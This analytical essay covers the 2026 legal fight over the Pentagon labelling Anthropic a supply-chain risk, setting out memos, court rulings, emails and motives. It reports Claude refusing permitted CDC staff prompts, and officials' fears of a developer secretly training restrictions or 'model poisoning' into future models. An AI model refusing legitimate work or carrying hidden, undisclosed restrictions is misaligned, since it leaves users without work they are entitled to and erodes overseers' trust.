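Government lawyers say the department labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it could no longer trust the company. Anthropic had refused a contract term the department considered essential, and its executives' behavior during the talks made officials wonder what the company might later build into Claude. On this account, officials treated Anthropic's public statements as evidence of its intentions and did not want to punish the company for making them.

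### Trust and opaque models

At the hearing on 30 July, James Harlow of the Justice Department compared Claude with a rifle. The military can take a rifle apart to check that it meets the specification. Nobody can inspect a frontier AI model that way, because its behavior comes from numbers produced by training, and reading them does not reveal what the model will do in every situation. The developer also knows far more about the model than the customer does. In Parloff's paraphrase, Harlow said that nothing prevents Anthropic from developing new policy positions and "baking them in" as restrictions, which it might or might not disclose. Because the Pentagon wants the newest models, it would face this danger again with every new version.

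Anthropic's training methods give this worry some substance. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in September, Judge Gregory Katsas described how the company trains Claude to follow a "constitution" of principles. He quoted Jared Kaplan's explanation that this training makes the model respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom", which are close to Amodei's reasons for the surveillance limit. The two limits were only contract terms, but a company that trains values into a model could also train it to refuse surveillance work, and a contract permitting "all lawful uses" would then be of little help to the department. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer in Washington, told the judges in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

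This could happen even if nobody at Anthropic were a traitor. An executive could approve a hidden restriction out of conscience, and soldiers might discover it only when Claude refused a task. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) defended the department on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that Judge Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when the supplier of a critical AI system keeps control over its lawful military uses.

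Most of this argument applies to every AI company. Lin asked Harlow whether drones were any different, since a supplier could slip a self-destruct component into any shipment. Harlow replied that AI differs even from ordinary software because the models are so large and opaque. But Lin noted in her August order that the government had conceded Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The department needs to trust its supplier because the models are opaque, but that doesn't explain why it stopped trusting Anthropic in particular. Harlow accepted that the government needed "articulable facts" (specific facts it could state) to justify that loss of trust, and he pointed to the Michael memo.

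### The Michael memo, step by step

The under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer attached Michael's four-page memo to their joint recommendation to Hegseth. Lin found that the memo was the only analysis behind the Section 3252 label. The file also contains a vendor's due-diligence report dated 26 February, but she found no evidence in it of the risks Michael described.

Early in the memo, Michael claimed that Anthropic "seeks to grant itself an operational veto" by "embedding unreasonably restrictive terms" in its contract, and that this met the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252. This legal claim is the weakest part of the memo, because a customer can see a contract term and reject it. Lin read the law as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Lawfare, a legal analysis site, also concluded that the statute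 did not fit.

His technical claim was more serious. He called AI models "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and warned that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during combat "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed".

Michael then had to explain why Anthropic was a hostile party. He wrote that the dispute had begun as a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation", and that the risk rose as the talks went on:

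1. Anthropic insisted on terms that would restrict the department more than the law does.
2. It asserted in the negotiations that it should have "an approval role in the operational decision chain".
3. In the final weeks it used the talks for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".
4. During active military operations, its leaders questioned a use of Claude that its existing contract with a main contractor clearly allowed.

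Michael concluded that Anthropic had become an "unacceptable national security threat".

Anthropic did insist on its terms, but they weren't new. Its lawyer, Mongan, told Lin it was hard to believe that a contract dispute over such familiar terms had become a supply-chain risk "all of a sudden" on 27 February.

The complaint about the press causes the government the most legal trouble, because Michael listed protected speech among the things that increased the risk. Harlow answered that officials may use speech as evidence of intent, and that a company's statements can help show whether it sees itself as the department's partner or adversary. That principle is reasonable, since courts often consider people's words when deciding what they meant to do. But the words have to point to the act officials fear, and Amodei's public statements explained why Anthropic would openly refuse two uses.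 Lin found that the government had identified no "articulable basis" for believing that the company had tried or planned to interfere with military operations.

Michael's complaint about "public relations" was about bargaining. He thought Anthropic was using reporters to pressure the department while the talks were still private. A customer could reasonably resent that and find another supplier. But Michael was talking to reporters too. In early February he complained publicly about an AI company that sells to the department and then won't let its product "do Department of War things". Lin quoted the remark in the March order reproduced as *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*.

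### The missile question and the "approval role"

Michael traced the alleged demand for an approval role to the negotiating meeting on 4 December. His hypothetical about hypersonic missiles dates from the same period, and Albergotti heard two versions of Amodei's answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei answered that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with Anthropic's view said the company had offered to exempt missile defense from its ban on autonomous weapons. A company spokesman called the Pentagon's version "patently false" and said every draft of Anthropic's contract language would have allowed missile defense.

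The accounts in court conflict just as much. According to AIChief's *Pentagon Anthropic nearly aligned court filing reveals*, Michael swore that Anthropic's leaders had told him about the required phone call, while Heck swore that no employee had ever said "that the company wanted that kind of role".

Michael also claimed less under oath than in his memo, where he wrote that Anthropic had claimed a place in the chain of operational decisions. The phone call was only a way around one of two contract limits and would not have given Anthropic a say in any other operation. The complaint was also out of date by the time he wrote the memo, because Amodei had told Hegseth at the meeting on 24 February that the military could use Claude to automate missile defense. The department therefore no longer had reason to think it would need to phone anyone about incoming missiles.

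A Pentagon official gave Albergotti a better objection: "You can't lead tactical ops by exception." An exemption for missile defense doesn't help a commander facing an emergency that the negotiators didn't foresee. This is a good reason to reject Anthropic's terms, but not a reason to think Anthropic would sabotage a system after the department rejected them.

### The question about a military operation

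Michael's complaint that Anthropic questioned a military operation probably concerns the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Albergotti reported that the software company Palantir had used Claude during the raid, and that an Anthropic employee later asked Palantir about the model's role. A senior Palantir executive, alarmed by the apparent disapproval, told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied expressing any concern. Albergotti's report fits Michael's sworn account of a remark to a software vendor, but Harlow spoke of an operation that was still under way, which fits a single raid less well.

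Lin asked Harlow what the executive's question had been. He said the details were not suitable for the public record. She asked whether the record ruled out an innocent question, such as whether it was a good idea to use Claude for that task. Harlow said it did, and that the main contractor had also grown concerned because someone had asked at all. He argued that it was not an executive's place to question how the military used the technology, because the question revealed a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a later model.

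If the executive objected morally to a use that the contract allowed, officials had some reason to wonder what else the company might object to. But the record does not establish the executive's reason. The department filed its entire record on the public docket, although courts can receive sensitive evidence in private. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei had already told the department that the company did not object.

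Katsas described the episode in stronger terms. He wrote that a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model "would perform as needed and intended". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contract, so the dispute alone would not make the model stop working, though it might make an official unsure whether he was allowed to use it.

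### The refused prompts at the CDC

The government's one concrete example of a built-in restriction getting in the way of official work was from 2025, when Claude refused prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Michael raised it in both of his declarations, though not in his summary of how the risk rose. Harlow called it an additional risk factor. He said a safeguard had stopped a federal agency from using Claude for a permitted purpose, and that the department feared the same thing could happen when lives were at stake.

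Mongan replied that all AI models have safeguards, and that the agency was using the commercial model, not the government one that Anthropic had built to prevent this problem. Lin found no sign that the agency thought anyone had added the restrictions maliciously or even carelessly.

The D.C. Circuit majority gave refusals of this kind more weight. Katsas wrote that built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked "on more than one occasion", and he counted this among the facts supporting the label. The episode shows that a safeguard designed for the general public can block legitimate government work, which is a good reason to test a model before relying on it. But it is poor evidence that Anthropic would hide a restriction, because the agency's staff noticed the refusals and the company helped remove them.

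### Amodei's leaked memo

On 27 February, hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, Amodei sent his staff an angry memo as rival OpenAI was announcing its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. He called the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and much of what the two were saying about them "just straight up lies". He told his staff that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, because it backed AI regulation, and because it had kept to its limits.

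Michael cited the memo in his declaration of 17 March, and Harlow told Lin that it showed hostility toward the department's leaders. The memo was hostile, but the technology news site The Information published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the label. *Anthropic vs DoW 6* quotes Parloff's observation that the memo appeared 17 minutes after Michael sent the 4 March email. Lin found no reference to the memo in Hegseth's determination and no sign that officials knew of it when he signed.

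The memo therefore cannot have been a reason for the original label. The government could still argue that it proved officials right about Anthropic's attitude, but Amodei wrote it after the Pentagon had announced the break, when almost any chief executive would have been angry. It is weak evidence of what he thought of the department in January. It may matter more to the department's decision on 3 June to reaffirm the designation, because officials had three months to read it before then.

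### From a kill switch to future versions

The largest gap in the government's case concerns the danger Michael emphasized most. In the memo, he warned that Anthropic could make its software stop working and endanger soldiers' lives. He repeated the warning under oath on 17 March, saying it was "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation.

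Anthropic answered with a declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, who ran its government business. He explained that the company's only role is to supply the model to the department or a main contractor, and that once the model is running on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot change its behavior or turn it off.

Michael had also warned that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced", a problem he called drift. According to Ramasamy, a deployed model is static and cannot change on its own. Anthropic cannot push updates to it and has to train a new model, which the department must test and approve before it replaces the old one. Government lawyers offered no evidence against Ramasamy's account.

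Michael's next declaration, dated 24 March, dropped the warning about interference during an operation and instead described the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were calling the threat "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliberately corrupt a version before delivering it. They told Lin that whether the company could access a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". They wrote that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously" change a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments.

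Mongan called this shift evidence of pretext because the government had kept the label but changed its reason for it. If Michael had really labeled Anthropic because it could switch Claude off, he should have reconsidered when he learned that it couldn't. Lin agreed that the changing explanations, along with the rushed process, made the official reasons look pretextual.

The government replied that its reasoning had not changed. Its lawyers presented Michael's declarations as a "fuller explanation" of what the department had thought at the time. The memo gives them some support, because in it Michael warned about an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" that might be hard to detect. The worry about future versions was therefore already there, but as a secondary concern that the lawyers emphasized after losing the main one.

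Michael may also have made an honest mistake. Lin wrote that his risk assessment was based on "a core misunderstanding" of how the technology works, and an official can sincerely fear something impossible. But an official who feared that a supplier could disable a weapon system would surely want to ask how, and Michael was already exchanging emails with Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic could easily have corrected the mistake.

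The worry about future versions is more plausible, but the government offered little evidence for it. The department and its cloud providers test each new model with prompts that resemble real tasks, and Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. These tests could miss a restriction that appears only in rare situations. The government could have called an expert to say so, but it introduced no evidence that the tests would fail. Michael had mentioned an audit of the Anthropic products already in use, and the government did not claim that the audit had found anything wrong. The department also decides when to install a new model, so it could have kept the version it had already tested while it looked for another supplier.

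### Deference to the department

The government's general answer to these gaps is that judges should not expect proof. Its lawyers wrote that predicting supply-chain risk is part of the department's "special expertise", and that courts should review such predictions with extreme deference. This makes sense, because an official who has to prevent sabotage can't wait until it happens, and he will bear the consequences of a mistake in a way that a judge will not.

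The D.C. Circuit was receptive to the government's case from the start. In April it refused to suspend the Section 4713 label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. In September the majority wrote that the president and the secretary must decide "how best to balance the competing risks", as quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

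At the May argument, Katsas suggested that the government's case could survive without the most disputed claims. Even without the heated rhetoric and the "kill switch in real time", he said, the department would still have an unpredictable model. Judge Neomi Rao added, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Amodei had made a similar point in his emails, arguing that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that the military should not use it for them. The department concluded instead that it needed a supplier who would leave that decision to the military.

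Lin accepted that she owed the department deference, but found that even "maximum deference" was not enough to uphold a prediction of sabotage that no specific facts supported. Deference helps the government less on the question of motive, because a judge who accepts that Hegseth knows more than she does about military risk still has to decide whether risk was his real reason.

The department also had to explain why it needed the label when it could have stopped buying Claude. Swingle said it had to act quickly. But Harlow told Lin in July that the department was still removing Anthropic's products and would finish by 30 September, almost seven months after Hegseth signed. The government also argued that its ordinary powers would not keep Claude out of products supplied by other contractors. Michael's memo does not mention that problem. Lin pointed to an existing rule that stops contractors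 from giving subcontracts worth more than $45,000 to a company the government has barred. The rule exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include some versions of Claude, so the government's point has some force. Lawfare suggested the simpler remedy of telling the main contractor on a particular contract not to use Anthropic.

Lin also tested the lost-trust argument by asking Harlow whether the government could cancel the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that they might be anti-American and it could no longer trust them. Harlow would not say that this would violate the First Amendment. He said it would depend on what facts the government could present, and that in Anthropic's case the government had more than a loss of trust.

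## How reporters and commentators read the emails

Most of the July coverage treated the emails as an account of a failed business relationship. Ramkumar and colleagues, who broke the story in the Wall Street Journal, described an "uneasy back-and-forth" and said the documents recorded how the relationship "initially soured". A day later The Next Web called the exchange tense and argued that the real fight was over "who decides how the US military uses frontier AI". It also noted that Gizmodo, a technology news site, had published the emails from the court record. The newsletter Internal Tech Emails later printed the start of one message under the heading "Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon".

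Judge Lin called the same negotiations "staid and respectful". Both descriptions can be right, since people often stay courteous while a deal is failing, but they suggest different motives for the label. Lin was comparing the private messages with the angry public posts of late February. If officials stayed calm while Amodei refused in private, something other than the refusal probably angered them, most likely his public criticism.

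A relationship that "soured" over three months sounds more like the government's account, in which the department gradually lost trust in a supplier. The Next Web's reading also helps the government, perhaps unintentionally. If the fight was over who decides, Hegseth may have applied the label because Anthropic would not accept the department's answer.

The Next Web's article strengthens that impression by going straight from Amodei's complaint that a draft would "completely remove our redlines" to Hegseth's designation "the next day". It leaves out Amodei's public statement of 26 February and Trump's post, so a reader would naturally conclude that the private refusal led directly to the label.

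### What was new in July

Reporters had covered much of this story by the end of March. On 24 February, Albergotti described the December quarrel over missile defense, so readers already knew that relations had gone bad early. Three days later, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported Michael's view that the government should have the final say over how it uses AI. In July, The Next Web presented this as the bigger issue behind the dispute.

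The 4 March email was also already public when Axios quoted it. Anthropic had filed it in court on 20 March, and TechCrunch's *New court filing reveals Pentagon told Anthropic the two sides were nearly aligned* had covered the filing six days before the Axios report. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) had reported on 5 March that the two sides were talking again after the break.

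The June filing added Amodei's and Michael's own words from January and February. Until then the public had anonymous accounts of the talks and sworn statements that each side had prepared for the lawsuits. The emails are better evidence of how Amodei and Michael dealt with each other because the two men wrote them before anyone had sued. They also let readers compare Michael's private messages with his public attack on Amodei as a liar with a "God-complex".

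### The reversal that never happened

The Next Web correctly reported that Judge Lin granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order against the government, in late March. But it also wrote, wrongly, that an appeals court "reversed that in April". The April decision came from the D.C. Circuit, which refused to suspend the Section 4713 label in the separate Washington case. It could not have reversed Lin's order, because appeals from her court go to the Ninth Circuit.

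The mistake matters to the question of motive because Lin had called the government's conduct "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", and a reader of the article would think a higher court had rejected her view. The judges in Washington were deciding only whether to pause a label while the case continued, and they did not rule against the company on the merits until September. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, reported for the same outlet that the vote was 2–1 and that Anthropic wanted the full court to reconsider.

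### Michael's investments

The Next Web called Michael "a conflicted negotiator" because he had held stock in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor of Anthropic. It credited The Guardian and ProPublica with reporting the holdings. ProPublica had published a searchable database of nearly 3,200 financial disclosure records, but the article that introduced it discusses other Pentagon officials and never mentions Michael. IBTimes UK's *Who is Emil Michael?* gives these dates:

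- March 2025: Michael disclosed an xAI stake worth between $500,000 and $1 million. He took office in May.
- July 2025: The department chose xAI's Grok as one of four commercial AI tools for the military.
- 18 December: The Office of Government Ethics issued a certificate stating that he would sell the stake to comply with conflict-of-interest law.
- 22 December: The department announced an agreement to put xAI's models on GenAI.mil.
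- 9 January 2026: He sold the stake for between $5 million and $25 million.

Officials disclose broad ranges instead of exact sums. The article's headline figure, a gain of $24 million, is close to the most these ranges allow, but the same filings are also consistent with a gain of about $4 million.

Richard Painter, an ethics lawyer in George W. Bush's White House, told reporters that no decent ethics lawyer would let a defense official keep AI stock while working on AI matters. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that Michael was "in full compliance with all ethics laws and regulations", but the department did not answer detailed questions.

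Painter's criticism concerns the period when Michael owned the shares, which includes his meeting with Anthropic's leaders on 4 December. Michael sold the shares on 9 January, the day Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. The sale came five days before Michael's email of 14 January and more than seven weeks before he wrote the memo behind the label.

xAI did stand to benefit from Anthropic's troubles. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported that it was the only leading AI lab bidding in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, apart from a limited role for OpenAI. But by March, a gain for xAI would no longer have made Michael richer, unless he had kept some interest that his disclosures do not show. The holdings raise a real question about his part in the xAI agreements and say little about why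 he turned against Anthropic.

His other investments fit the dates better but are less connected to the dispute. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, found that he had disclosed $2 million to $10 million of stock in Perplexity, an AI search company on whose board he had served. Gizmodo's *Pentagon’s Biggest Champion of Blacklisting Anthropic Has a Few Million Reasons* suggested that the stake might have given him "ulterior motives". But the disclosure dates from when he took office, and Perplexity had no direct contract with the Defense Department. It did have an agreement to offer its search engine to all federal agencies, so it might have gained from Anthropic's exclusion. Jacobin's *A Top Pentagon AI Gatekeeper Has a Stake in Anthropic’s Rival* (2026), which carried The Lever's report, said more carefully that Michael "may have a financial incentive" to favor certain firms.

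Judge Lin's finding of retaliation did not depend on any of this. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* summarized her August ruling as finding that the label was retaliation for public criticism of the administration's position in the negotiations. Proof of a financial motive could even complicate a First Amendment claim, because an official who labels a company to enrich himself is acting corruptly and on a pretext, but is not punishing the company for its speech.

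### The OpenAI deal

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of Hegseth's post about Anthropic. Hegseth did not sign the formal designation until four days later, though some accounts say the deal came hours after the label. In The New York Times, *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) presented the label and the OpenAI agreement as two results of the same ultimatum. The timing raises the suspicion that officials pushed Anthropic out to make room for a competitor they preferred. Gizmodo reported that Michael had advised and invested in Tools for Humanity, another company run by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

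The department did not need the label to make room for OpenAI, since it could buy from both companies. Michael told a podcast that he was "not biased" and wanted "all of them", in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026). The department also brought xAI onto its classified systems and was trying to add Google. On 19 February, Axios had quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that classified work would require "a new or modified agreement", so OpenAI's deal seems to have come together in little more than a week. The department had good reason to move that fast, because it was about to lose its only classified supplier.

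The terms of OpenAI's deal are better evidence of motive than its timing. Fortune described the deal as similar to Anthropic's. If officials gave OpenAI the protections they had refused Anthropic, the two limits cannot have been the real problem, and hostility to Anthropic becomes a likelier explanation. If OpenAI accepted weaker terms, the department simply signed with the company that agreed to what it wanted.

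Amodei took the second view of the terms. In his leaked memo, quoted by Gizmodo, he told staff that Anthropic had "held our red lines with integrity" while others produced "safety theater". Axios also doubted in March that OpenAI's wording would be enough for a deal with Anthropic. Anthropic can't easily argue both that OpenAI's safeguards were empty and that the Pentagon gave OpenAI what it had denied Anthropic.

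### The case for the Pentagon

In *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War*, written after Lin's August ruling, the pseudonymous military blogger CDR Salamander (2026) defended the department's decision. He relied on an interview Michael gave to the Ruthless podcast, not on the emails. Salamander had once planned operations in Kabul for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, where allied governments restricted what their troops could do. In his example, a district might have 2,500 soldiers, of whom only 100 could take part in combat missions. He thought Anthropic's limits would put commanders in the same position, which made the department's decision "unavoidable".

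His experience supports the argument, because a restriction that looks small in a contract can make a tool useless to the person planning a mission. But coalition planners worked around their allies' restrictions or used other troops, and the coalition did not declare those allies saboteurs.

On the podcast, Michael gave a fuller version of the December quarrel. He said he first asked about using AI to pick out decoys and aim a laser when a swarm of drones attacks a base where a thousand soldiers are asleep. Even by his account, Anthropic's side was flexible on this and answered that they could probably work something out. He said he then asked the disputed question about hypersonic missiles in front of 20 people, some of them former soldiers who were furious at the answer.

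Other parts of his account are unreliable. He said Hegseth gave Anthropic a week to settle, but the ultimatum allowed three days. He also said that on the Thursday before the deadline, Anthropic pulled out while comparing Trump, Musk and Altman to dictators. The comparison sounds like a hostile paraphrase of the memo Amodei sent his staff a day later.

The calm tone of the emails may have a different explanation. Michael said that the department depended on a single AI supplier and that he needed "time to get other vendors in the door". Officials may therefore have put up with Amodei's private refusals because they could not yet replace Claude, then acted on 27 February because OpenAI was ready, regardless of what Amodei had said in public the day before. This is the best answer to Lin's inference from the private negotiations, and it fits the dates. However, Michael was not under oath, and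 a ready replacement explains why the department could drop Anthropic but not why it also labeled the company a security risk.

Fortune also reports that by 7 March, two days before Anthropic sued, Michael had warned on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model" by training it to hallucinate or ignore instructions. That weakens Anthropic's charge that the government changed its story in court, since Michael had already voiced this concern before the lawsuit.

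Michael also had practical reasons to dislike the weapons limit. According to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon's Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*, the dispute over autonomous weapons grew out of a debate about Golden Dome, Trump's planned missile defense program. Michael came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle while the military was trying to give more autonomy to swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles. This supports the view that he objected to the contract terms themselves.

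### Politics and personal dislike

Conservative coverage also raised a political motive. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump’s War Department?* pointed out that AI staff from the Biden administration had joined Anthropic, and that the same administration had accepted the two limits in a 2024 contract. On the Ruthless podcast, Michael complained that a "chosen one company", evidently Anthropic, had helped write Biden's executive order on AI and had been "anointed as a winner".

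CDR Salamander reproduced these remarks to defend the Pentagon, but they may help Anthropic more. The First Amendment protects a company's efforts to influence AI policy, so an official who punished Anthropic for those efforts would be retaliating. Michael did not say that the department applied the label for this reason, and he also had many objections to the contract.

Other reporters blamed personalities. In early March, Hornstein and a colleague at The Information called the dispute part battle over principles and part grudge match. Axios reported that almost everyone else involved in the talks thought Claude would have become the military's default AI if not for Hegseth and Amodei. The emails can't confirm this, because Hegseth didn't write any of them. Proof that Hegseth disliked Amodei would not settle the legal question either, because it matters whether he resented Amodei's public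 statements or simply found him impossible to do business with.

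## Was it the public criticism or the contract refusal?

Anthropic's retaliation claim fails if the refusal alone would have led the Pentagon to apply the label, even if officials also resented what Amodei said in public. In their reply brief to Judge Lin, government lawyers argued that if Anthropic had turned down the contract term "without making any public statements", the department "still would have assessed the same risk". Lin rejected this argument in her August order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A month later, the D.C. Circuit majority decided that the refusal was the reason for the label.

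The two explanations are hard to separate because Amodei's statement of 26 February both rejected the department's last offer and publicly criticized it. What officials did the next day could have been a response to either.

### Whether refusing a term is speech

The government's lawyers first argued that Lin did not need to look for a motive, because "no speech or expressive conduct is at issue" in a contract dispute. If they are right, punishing Anthropic would not have violated the First Amendment, however harsh the punishment, though it might have broken other laws.

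The law professor Michael Dorf raised a similar doubt in *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?*, published on Dorf on Law the week Anthropic sued. He imagined a company called Humane Traps that sells live traps for wolves and coyotes to the National Park Service. The contract lets the agency use the traps only to move animals to places where their numbers have fallen. The agency then asks for a new term permitting any lawful use. The company refuses because it suspects the agency wants to kill the animals to please ranchers, and the government penalizes the company.

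Dorf has no doubt that this would be retaliation, but he thinks the government would be retaliating for conduct, namely the company's refusal to take part in something it considered wrong. People who refuse on principle often express opinions about the matter, but in his view the refusal itself is still not speech. He compares the case to Hobby Lobby's, in which the retailer's owners objected on religious grounds to covering some forms of contraception. They relied mainly on a statute protecting religious freedom, not on freedom of speech. That statute would not help Anthropic, whose objections are not religious.

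Dorf added two caveats. The first involves *303 Creative*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make a web designer create websites expressing a message she opposed. A language model is partly built out of expression, so Anthropic might argue that a demand for a custom version of Claude is a demand for speech. Anthropic did not argue this in its complaint, and Dorf did not say whether the argument would succeed. The second caveat, which matters more to the actual case, is that officials may have punished Anthropic for other things it said, even if the refusal is not speech. Dorf thought the posts of 27 February were close to an admission of this.

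The First Amendment scholar Clay Calvert wrote in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* (2026) that the government had allegedly punished Anthropic for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its viewpoint, a phrase that covers both the public criticism and the contract refusal. By Dorf's reasoning, expressing a view is speech and sticking to it in a contract is conduct. Calvert did not make that distinction, but his list of what had strengthened Anthropic's case began with the company's decision to go public.

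Anthropic has also blurred the distinction between criticism and refusal. In its emergency motion in Washington, it described the label as retaliation for refusing to remove Claude's safety limitations, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that, in its October request for a rehearing, the company warned that American companies could be punished for refusing Pentagon demands. Both descriptions support the government's account of what happened, unless the refusal itself counts as speech.

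Judge Lin did not have to decide whether it does. She found that what Anthropic had told the department and the public about its two limits, and the reasons for them, was protected speech. She cited *Janus*, the union case Anthropic relied on, and the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*. In *Vullo*, a New York regulator had allegedly pressed insurers to cut ties with the gun-rights group because of its advocacy. The Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a group's "business practices and relationships" instead of its speech. *Vullo* refutes the government's claim that a business dispute cannot involve speech, but it does not refute Dorf's argument, because the NRA's advocacy was separate from its insurance business, while Anthropic's was about the contract term it had refused.

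The D.C. Circuit majority also accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected, so the disagreement between the judges is about cause.

### What a silent refusal would have brought

Because Lin had found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that Hegseth would have taken the same measures against a company that refused the contract terms but kept quiet.

Michael's memo gives this claim some support. He wrote near the beginning of the memo that Anthropic's restrictive terms were enough to meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. He was probably wrong about the law, but an official can act on a mistaken view of it. If he believed what he wrote, he thought the department could label a company for its terms alone.

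The rest of the memo is less helpful to the government. Michael wrote that the dispute had begun as a "potentially manageable" negotiation. He wrote that Anthropic's insistence on its terms first raised the risk, and that other conduct, including its behavior in the press, raised it further. Elsewhere in the memo, one reason he gave for distrusting the company was that it had "opted to publicly spat with DoW". If Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly, he would not have had that reason. He might still have reached the same conclusion, but he did not write that he would have.

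James Harlow, the Justice Department lawyer, had the same difficulty at the July hearing. Lin asked whether the facts behind the loss of trust were the refusal and the executive's question about a military operation. According to Parloff's live account, Harlow added others, including that Anthropic had publicly disclosed the contract dispute in late February and said the department was threatening the company. Counting a public statement among the reasons for the risk makes it hard to argue that the risk would have been the same without any public statements.

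Lawyers often prove or disprove retaliation by comparing the plaintiff with someone who did the same thing without speaking out. Nobody can make that comparison here, because no vendor refused the department's terms quietly. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that no other vendor had raised the same concerns.

The Ninth Circuit had recently rejected a retaliation claim by a federal employees' union in *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump*. The union had cited hostile remarks in talking points that accompanied an executive order, but the court found that the president would have issued the order anyway for national security reasons. Lin distinguished that case because the order itself contained no retaliatory language, while Trump and Hegseth expressed their hostility in the measures themselves. The difference is real, but it is better evidence that officials were hostile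 than that they would have spared a company that stayed silent.

### The email at AR 7

Government lawyers needed evidence that the department had privately begun to distrust Anthropic for reasons unrelated to the public quarrel. They picked a message from 46 pages of emails (AR 7), in which Michael referred to "the threat environment" and the need for "trust". They argued that the department was already questioning its trust in Anthropic during the negotiations.

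Lin thought they had misread the message, and that Michael was asking Anthropic to trust the department and its "principle of all lawful use cases", not saying that the department had stopped trusting Anthropic.

Her reading fits what the two men were arguing about. Amodei wanted the limits in writing because a supplier that agrees to "all lawful uses" has to depend on officials' restraint, and he did not want to. "The threat environment" presumably refers to the foreign dangers that make the military want freedom of action. If so, Michael was giving Amodei a reason to accept the term, not describing Anthropic as a threat.

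The message also resembles Michael's warning of 4 February, reported by The Next Web, that Anthropic had one more chance to "align on core principles". In both, he treated the disagreement as one of principle and tried to persuade Anthropic. He would have had little reason to try if he had suspected sabotage.

The government had a better argument available than the one its lawyers made. Someone who has to ask for trust may begin to distrust the people who doubt him, and Michael could have concluded from Amodei's insistence on written limits that Anthropic saw the military as a danger. But that would be resentment at Anthropic's distrust, and the government needed to show a fear that Anthropic would tamper with Claude. The words quoted from the message do not mention tampering or the model's security.

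Even an open statement of distrust at AR 7 might have been a reaction to publicity. Michael probably wrote the message between mid-January and mid-February, judging by its place in the file. Newspapers had begun to describe the negotiations in January, and Amodei published his essay that month. On that dating, though, the message still came before Amodei's statement of 26 February.

On summary judgment, Lin had to draw reasonable inferences in the government's favor. She could rule against it only if she concluded that no reasonable factfinder could side with it, and finding her own reading of the email more natural was not enough. But this rule did not help the government much because the evidence was so slight. Even if a factfinder accepted that Michael had begun to doubt Anthropic, the government would still have to show that his doubts would have led Hegseth to apply the label.

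### Two years of approval and an awkward concession

Lin gave several other reasons for doubting that the refusal alone would have led to the label. One was that the government had kept approving Anthropic for more sensitive work during the two years the two limits had been in force. Besides its Top Secret facility clearance, the company received the highest levels of federal cloud security certification for unclassified data in June 2025. In August it agreed with the General Services Administration to supply Claude to all three branches of government. The head of Anthropic's government business testified that, apart from the argument over the limits, government customers had given Claude only positive feedback.

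This shows that officials did not regard the limits as a sign of disloyalty. It is weaker evidence about what they would do once Anthropic refused to drop the limits. Nobody told the company to drop them until the fall of 2025, and Hegseth did not make "any lawful use" a general requirement until January. A customer can accept a restriction for years and still be angry when the supplier rejects a direct demand to remove it.

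The D.C. Circuit majority drew the opposite conclusion from the same two years. In the passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Judge Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had advocated AI safety since its founding. The department still awarded the company the $200 million contract and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Katsas concluded that advocacy could not have been the cause of the designation.

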